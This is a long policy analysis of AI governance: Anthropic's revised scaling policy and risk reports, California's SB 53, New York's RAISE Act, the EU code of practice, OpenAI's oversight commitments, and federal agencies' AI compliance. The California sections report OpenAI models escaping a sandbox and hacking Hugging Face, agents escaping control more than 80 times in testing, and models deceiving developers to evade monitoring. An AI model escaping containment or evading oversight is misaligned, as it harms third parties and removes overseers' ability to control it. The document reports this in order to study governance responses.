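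Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand an external review even when the policy doesn't require one, and to approve or reject the choice of reviewer. It also made regular briefings for the Trust a formal requirement. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not demand a review of the August 2026 report. However, Anthropic had already begun inviting reviewers voluntarily.

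In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the update described.

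The second report appeared on August 14 and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes two changes. Anthropic raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and it disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company that only had to declare itself compliant would have had little reason to mention the gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, so readers could see that the company was reporting against a different standard.

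Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research considerably. Version 3.0 of its policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 specified that progress meant gains in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define.

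METR next assessed the models as of July 15, a week after that last change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

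On November 10, 2026, Anthropic determined from its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models that it had met the threshold. It disclosed this in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. That is a poor way to report one of the most important findings in a system that depends on public explanation. Anthropic also did not publish enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the conclusion.

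It is also unclear what the determination triggers. External review becomes compulsory only for a report covering a model that crosses the threshold, and the day before the determination, Anthropic had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross it. Anthropic had expected to finish most of its Roadmap goals by the time AI could dramatically speed up research, but when it made the determination, the central records were still unfinished and the constitution goal was no longer on the Roadmap.

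Even so, that month Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for safety and security, not to any incident. This is decent evidence that a company can slow down without a fixed rule. But the policy did not require the delay, so Amodei's judgment may deserve more credit than the published goals. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

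### Whether a rewritable goal can bind

Critics of version 3 think Anthropic gave up the part that mattered. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. In Mowshowitz's view, this makes it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

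Anthropic did gain from looking responsible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei doesn't single out the promise to pause, but some of those recruits probably had it in mind. If so, the promise helped Anthropic hire people before the company withdrew it.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, gives a partial answer in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later abandon.

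The problem with letting a company rewrite its own goals is that it would most want to do so when they are hard to meet, which is also when a promise is most useful. People most need assurance that Anthropic will test a model when a competitor is about to launch something better. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

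Anthropic's own history also supports the critics on one point. Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will be a "forcing function" that makes busy departments cooperate, and cites the old policy's success with ASL-3 as evidence. But the old policy made the safeguards a condition for launching a model, whereas a team that misses a Roadmap goal can still launch. The success with ASL-3 is therefore better evidence for launch conditions than for published targets.

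The most persuasive defence comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. A false promise can do harm, since a government that believes AI companies will stop by themselves may see no need to prepare. But GovAI is concerned that the Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. It thinks that whether the update does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies react.

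GovAI's argument works only if Anthropic would have broken the old promise, and the record up to 2025 doesn't settle whether it would have. Anthropic met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost and adjusted the details when they became awkward, but it never faced a safeguard that would have kept it out of the market for a year. In October 2026 the critic Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the promise to slow or stop among his complaints about the company. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices that Anthropic had made anyway, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-based companies (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Those choices are a fair reason to trust Anthropic's current leaders, but they offer less protection if those leaders change their minds or leave.

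A company can fix a minimum that it knows it can meet and set adjustable goals above it. Anthropic does some of this already, since it plans to maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The weakness is that the same people can amend the minimum and the goals by the same procedure. Requiring the Trust's consent and a month's public notice for any change that lowers the minimum would add little burden and answer much of the criticism.

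Before Anthropic's rewrite, other companies had already left themselves room to change course. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that the company's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. OpenAI's clause is better because outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it, but OpenAI itself decides whether the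 conditions are met.

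## The case that only outside law makes internal duties bind

OpenAI wrote the clause that lets it judge when it may relax its safeguards. On the legal view, every internal duty has this defect, because whoever writes a duty can also delete it, and will most want to when it becomes burdensome. A duty therefore binds only if someone outside the organisation can punish a breach and the organisation can't take that power away.

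The other four views rely on tools that leaders can withdraw. Microsoft's security questions for all staff lasted little more than a year, and Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. A chief executive can also move a named owner to another job or choose a friendlier auditor.

The director of the water authority ordered the chlorine tests and could cancel them on May 31. If state law required the tests and a state inspector could fine the authority for skipping them, the director would have to persuade the legislature to change the law before cancelling them. Supporters of the legal view think internal tools are still useful, because somebody inside has to run the tests, but that they survive pressure only when dropping them would get the boss into legal trouble.

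### What California requires inside a company

California's main law on the most capable models is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

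Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model could do this by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control, for example. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides to release a model, how it protects the model's weights, and how its internal governance ensures that the other parts are carried out.

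Under SB 53, the company still chooses the owner, the action and the success criterion, so the law doesn't set the level of safety. It adds evidence for outsiders and a consequence, the two parts of the six-part test that voluntary policies most often lack.

With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

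*California SB 53* (2025), as published by ETO AGORA, protects employees who work on critical safety risks. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from anyone accused in it. Employees can therefore raise concerns with the board without going through the chief executive.

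The consequence of a violation is much weaker. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01%. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

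SB 53 also only partly solves the problem behind the legal view, because a company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can punish a company for breaking a promise or lying about it, but not for openly withdrawing it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

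Its main addition is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which must register by January 1 and help pay for the office. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Members of the public can't sue under the Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that Illinois has a similar law that starts the same day but also requires independent audits.

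The European Union regulates companies' internal organisation most closely. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

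Commitment 8 of the code requires a signatory to define, assign and document responsibility for managing systemic risk. The results of its assessments must reach the board or an equivalent body, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Pentagon's Pathway, which left each component to find its own resources, would not meet that requirement.

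| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In use, with fines under the AI Act available since August 2, 2026 |
| Framework | The company sets the content and must follow it | The same | The code prescribes much of the process |
| Responsibility inside the company | The company describes its own arrangements | The same | The company must assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, with resources |
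| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | Only the state's general labour law | No retaliation against staff who inform the authorities |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

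For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty is $300 million. The European Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A manager who wants to skip a test has far more to fear from this than from California's penalty. But the Commission's powers were only four months old in December 2026, so the threat is still largely untested.

### California and OpenAI

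In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk, which the group read as triggering protections against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those protections only when a model could also act on its own for long periods. The attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

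Whoever was right, the dispute shows a flaw in requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. A vague framework makes a breach harder to prove, so SB 53 gives companies an incentive to write vague ones.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because nobody died or was injured and the damage wasn't catastrophic.

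An incident can be reportable without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer might argue that the exception didn't apply. But a reporting rule that leaves this open after an attack of that size is a poor one.

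On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit makes two claims, both under laws much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

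IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and injunctions. The injunctions probably matter most, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and punish it for contempt if it didn't. The complaint draws on OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Outsiders would have struggled to learn that without an official who could issue a subpoena.

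OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Federal attempts to override the states

State laws can also lose their force, though that takes more work than editing a company policy. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a vote the California Attorney General welcomed in *California Has Preserved Its Ability to Respond to AI, Keep Consumers Safe*.

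President Trump then tried an executive order. Issued on December 11, 2025, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that the order lacks the force of an act of Congress, so it can't cancel a state law by itself. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it outrageous for the federal government to do nothing while telling states to do nothing too, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

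Companies can also challenge AI laws in court. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination, until the court had dealt with xAI's request for a longer block, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

California and New York were still strengthening their rules in November 2026. On November 18, California published recommendations for tougher legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). But Congress could override most of these state rules with a short clause. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the RAISE Act lets New York's new office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, as Davis Polk notes.

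### The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI

A government can also make a company's internal arrangements binding without passing a new law. OpenAI began as a charity, so in 2025 it needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. They used that leverage to obtain promises about who decides on safety.

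Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, also gets a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

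The most important clause for the legal view bars either side from terminating the memorandum without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot release itself from the memorandum, though it can amend its Preparedness Framework whenever it likes. Disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. *Update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes this testimony, but in September 2026 it could find no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also found that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from test environments before the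 attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also had a year to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition. With under two months left, OpenAI had appointed two new directors and put each of them on both boards.

The attorneys general therefore secured a right to stop a launch but not the staff to judge when to use it. Their leverage was also unusual, because it depended on a company needing permission to stop being a charity, which Anthropic, Google and Meta never needed.

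### What a company tells its investors

A company that offers shares to the US public must file a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that document contained a false statement about something important, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to show intent to deceive. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

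Suppose a prospectus says the company tests every model for knowledge of weapons before launch. Investors buy 100 million shares at $80. Leaked emails then show that the company was already skipping the test when it issued the prospectus, and the price falls to $60. The investors can claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion, which is two thousand times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. The company can reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

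The threat of a lawsuit has an effect before anyone sues, because directors and bankers want proof of each factual claim before they put their names to it. A lawyer will therefore ask the head of testing for the records. This may be partly why Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

But a company can protect itself by promising little and warning of many risks. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. One warning is that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". Investors who bought shares after reading that will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned. A warning is a weaker defence if it presents as a possibility something the company knows has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders'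 claims against Alphabet proceed on that ground over a hidden privacy flaw, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The larger limitation is that this law protects only investors. If skipping a test speeds up a profitable launch and the harm falls on strangers, the shareholders may have lost nothing. SB 53 has the opposite gap because it doesn't count a fall in share value as damage. The two laws together cover more than either does alone, but neither gives an injured stranger a claim.

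### Why an executive order is easy to withdraw

A president's order to federal agencies is like a boss's instruction to staff. If an agency ignores it, the president can object, but a member of the public usually can't sue the agency. Such orders normally end with a paragraph stating that they create no legally enforceable rights. The next president can also cancel the orders.

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 is the standard example. It required agencies to name Chief AI Officers and told OMB to write the guidance that became M-24-10. It also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies training very large models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation, according to Alston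 & Bird's summary, and told OMB to revise its memoranda. The revocation required no vote by a legislature, and it immediately removed the basis for the companies' duty to report.

What OMB kept and dropped in M-25-21 is good evidence for the legal view. Agencies still have to publish compliance plans and inventories of their AI, both of which Congress had required in laws passed in 2020 and 2022. OMB dropped the duty to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, which no comparable statute required. Chief AI Officers are an exception. No statute required them, but OMB kept them, evidently because the new administration found them useful.

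A statute can also let people sue. The Privacy Act of 1974 allows individuals to sue a federal agency over its handling of their records, and Congress could give a similar right to anyone who loses a benefit because of an untested AI system.

Congress could also impose a budget condition that forbids agencies to spend money on any high-impact system that lacks a signed impact assessment. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who spend money without authority face discipline, and those who do so knowingly and wilfully can face prison. These penalties would give the IRS executive who accepts the risk of an untested system a personal reason to read test results first. But such conditions usually last one year, so Congress has to keep renewing them.

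Courts can sometimes act even without a law on AI. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many had their hours cut. Some of them sued, and in 2018 a judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public proper notice. Winning took about two years, and the judge ruled on the procedure, not on whether the algorithm was any good.

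### The case against relying on law

Legislators are slow, and they tend to write rules for the dangers they can already picture. When they wrote SB 53, they had deaths and billion-dollar losses in mind. Seven months after the law took effect, the most alarming incident so far was a break-in that killed nobody. Opponents of the law, such as the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, had a different complaint. The group argued that the law would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of dealing with demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection has become less convincing since July 2026.

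A better objection is that companies will do only the legal minimum, which is low under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

Worse, the law may lead companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker in several places. The older framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and the new one does not. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one applies largely to models released outside the company. The new framework says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, where the older one provides for outside testing.

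OpenAI can therefore keep its ambitious promises in one document and face SB 53's penalties mainly for breaking the more modest promises in another. This is predictable, because the law punishes companies for breaking promises but not for failing to make them.

Supporters of the legal view can reply that the law should therefore set the tests itself, so that a company gains nothing by promising less. They can add that companies weaken voluntary promises anyway, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on competent people writing the tests.

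Governments can also punish a company for keeping a commitment. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to Nolan.

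California is trying to build the expertise that good tests would need. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 will require AI auditors to register with the state and bar them from audits where they have a conflict of interest. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

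### An industry body with a regulator behind it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a middle course, an industry-funded body that would write and enforce its own standards. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees US brokers. FINRA examines its members' books and can fine or expel a member.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on it, though there was still no consensus on how to proceed. Two weeks later, the White House Accord committed its signatories to meet regularly about standards, a much weaker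 commitment than creating a body that can fine them.

Such a body could hire people who understand the models and could update a test in weeks. It would also ease the fear that careful companies will lose out to careless ones, since all would face the same test. But the largest companies could write standards that only they can afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

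FINRA can answer that complaint because it is only partly private. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Federal law also requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. If an AI industry body had no similar backing from Congress, a company that disliked a ruling could resign.

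## Do government agencies carry out the duties they are given?

US federal agencies are a good first test of these views because they have had written duties, named officials and firm deadlines for AI since 2024, and auditors and reporters have checked on them repeatedly. Agencies have mostly published the required plans and appointed the officials, but they have been much less reliable at testing their AI systems and keeping records of the tests.

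### Plans and appointments

The broadest study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), covers M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum. It draws on a search of public documents from 266 agencies up to October 20, 2024, and on anonymous interviews with some Chief AI Officers. Of the 35 large agencies, 30 had published a compliance plan or a statement that they used no AI the memo covered. All 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had published plans, 19 by the deadline and five within weeks after it. By contrast, only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 executive order required.

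Wang and colleagues largely credit the White House for the improvement. It paid much more attention to whether agencies carried out each requirement, OMB told agencies to post their AI inventories at a standard web address, and a central website tracked which agencies had done what. They also cite a GAO review of 13 AI management and hiring requirements due by March 2024, which found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

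That explanation is plausible, but the study can't prove it. The two sets of agencies overlap only partly, and the 2019 plans were about regulating other people's AI, which may be harder to write about than an agency's own. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reports that some agencies told GAO they hadn't known the 2019 order applied to them, which is good evidence for the more mundane administrative view. GAO recommended that the White House science office tell them, and the office replied that nothing required it to.

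Of the 80 Chief AI Officers that agencies had publicly named, 71 (89%) already held another post, most often chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. Agencies may have appointed more than 80, since some may have told OMB about an appointment without posting it on their websites.

Funding was also scarce. About 65% of the 266 agencies did not ask Congress for specific AI funding for 2025. Outside the Defense Department, the average request to support a Chief AI Officer's operations was $270,000, which might pay for one or two people. But agencies had written many of these requests before the final memo came out in March 2024, and some paid for AI from their general technology budgets.

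The 42 compliance plans covered the easiest points most often. Thirty-seven mentioned a governance body, 32 described its goals, and 14 explained how it would achieve them. On generative AI, 25 agencies had written internal guidance, 14 had set up safeguards, and 9 described how those safeguards worked. The interviews made Wang and colleagues worry about "compliance theater", in which following the rules replaces leadership. Their study measured whether documents existed and what they covered, so it can't show whether any AI system became safer.

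Agencies did worse with the next round of plans, due under M-25-21 on September 30, 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found only about 20 plans. Nine of the 24 large agencies had published neither a plan nor a strategy, and two had published only a strategy, which leaves about 13 with a plan. A government shutdown began the day after the deadline, so some of the missing plans may have been late. Several of the published plans were close copies of the previous year's, including the Energy Department's, which described its problems with data and computing in almost the same words.

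The Small Business Administration (SBA) failed to carry out even its easy duties. Congress has required agencies to publish AI inventories since 2022, but the SBA did not publish its first until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. GAO found that the SBA had no policy assigning anyone to do the reporting. In September 2026, 14 months after the deadline for having an AI governance board, the agency's inspector general still thought it needed one, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA officials had told GAO in the spring about an "AI governance council", so the council either did not count as a board or was not doing a board's work.

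### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. In the following weeks, FedScoop collected replies and inventories from 28 agencies. These fall into several groups, and some agencies belong in more than one.

| What the agency did | Which agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that it had complied | Labor (one high-impact system), Veterans Affairs (90) and NASA (one, with gaps in its record) |
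| Met some of the requirements | State (two systems with no appeal process listed) and the Environmental Protection Agency (one system) |
| Reclassified systems as not high-impact | Energy (two) and the Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Retired systems or moved them back to development | Veterans Affairs (four) and State (one pilot) |
| Used a waiver | Energy, one of the few to do so |
| Reported no high-impact AI | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission and SBA |
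| Published no update and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation |

The Department of Veterans Affairs has the best record here. Its 90 systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, so it had far more to do than Labor, whose only high-impact system removes personal details from documents. The threat of having to switch a system off sometimes works. Veterans Affairs retired four systems or moved them back to development, which took them out of use or outside the high-impact rules, and Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short.

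The evidence of compliance is thin. Veterans Affairs filled in nine fields for each of 90 systems, but none of OMB's questions required test results. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory, posted the week before, listed the monitoring as still in development and the independent review as not completed.

Reclassifying a system can be legitimate. The two that Energy downgraded, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office work and a tool for building similar assistants. Neither seems to be a principal basis for decisions about anybody's rights, so the original label was probably a mistake. But reclassifying a system exempts it from all seven practices, so it is also the easiest way for an agency to avoid them when a system really is dangerous.

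This may be why waivers, which take far more paperwork, are so rare. None of the compliance plans from autumn 2025 reported an approved waiver, and after the April deadline FedScoop found few agencies using one. The Energy Department waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos, but it doesn't classify the tool as high-impact, so the review apparently wasn't required anyway. The small number of waivers is therefore weak evidence of how many agencies are complying.

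### What happened after the deadline

Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. The department has over 50 high-impact systems in various stages of deployment, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search for a match in a biometric database. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department downgraded several systems and upgraded one.

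The department explained one of the downgrades, saying that the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications, works as an advanced search tool and isn't a principal basis for any decision. That is debatable, since the tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but readers can at least challenge a published reason. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity system for travellers, and it deleted the risk information it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this perhaps the most troubling entry of all. When an agency can change a system's label and also remove the evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the new label is right.

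In January, the Justice Department's inventory listed nine deployed high-impact systems at the FBI, none of which had met any of the requirements, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The department had still posted no update in August. That month, the FBI's Chief AI Officer said that the bureau had 139 approved uses of AI, up from 50 in the January inventory, and that a review board tests each one in several environments. The FBI may therefore have done some of the required work since January, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

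Also in August, OPM issued a memo that could exempt many hiring systems from the rules. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM thinks AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. OMB lists hiring among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, so the memo's effect depends on what counts as support. If a program ranks 400 applications and the manager reads only the first 20, the program nominally supports the manager's decision but in practice eliminates the other 380 applicants.

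### Five systems at the tax agency

The inventories are self-reported by agencies. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) went beyond those reports and published an audit of five high-impact systems that the IRS was already using to help select work, such as tax returns to examine.

Two of five IRS systems had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Only one system had records of how staff had tested the quality of its data.

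Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data for all five systems and judged it fit for use. They may well have, but without records nobody can repeat the checks or find out what they missed. There was some reason to worry about the data, because all five systems draw on the same warehouse of tax information. The warehouse's internal web page includes advice to staff not to rely on the warehouse in place of the original sources for operational decisions.

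The managers responsible agreed that better records would help, but the audit, quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, concludes that they "did not prioritize" writing or standardising the procedures. The managers also said that the Treasury's guidance on how to implement M-25-21 had not arrived by July 2026, three months after the deadline. The IRS had issued its own detailed policy in February without waiting for that guidance. Still, a bureau can reasonably hesitate to redo its paperwork if its parent department might soon ask for something different.

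M-25-21 required the IRS to stop using any of these systems that still lacked an assessment in April, unless it had a waiver. Instead, the IRS promised to finish the assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November, seven months late. The audit did lead the IRS to adopt standard procedures for checking data quality on July 13, while the auditors were still at work.

TIGTA audited only five of the 225 systems in the inventory, and chose them because they shared a purpose and a source of data. The audit can't show what share of IRS systems lack records, or whether any of the five unfairly singled out taxpayers. It does show that gaps existed months after the deadline, at an agency with one of the most precise AI policies in government.

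Gaps may be worse for systems that agencies leave off their inventories. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that the IRS inventory of June 2025 omitted several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. If a system is missing from the inventory, no one is likely to ask for its impact assessment. GAO also notes that the IRS had carried out only 2 of 16 recommendations from three earlier reports on tax enforcement, which dealt partly with AI.

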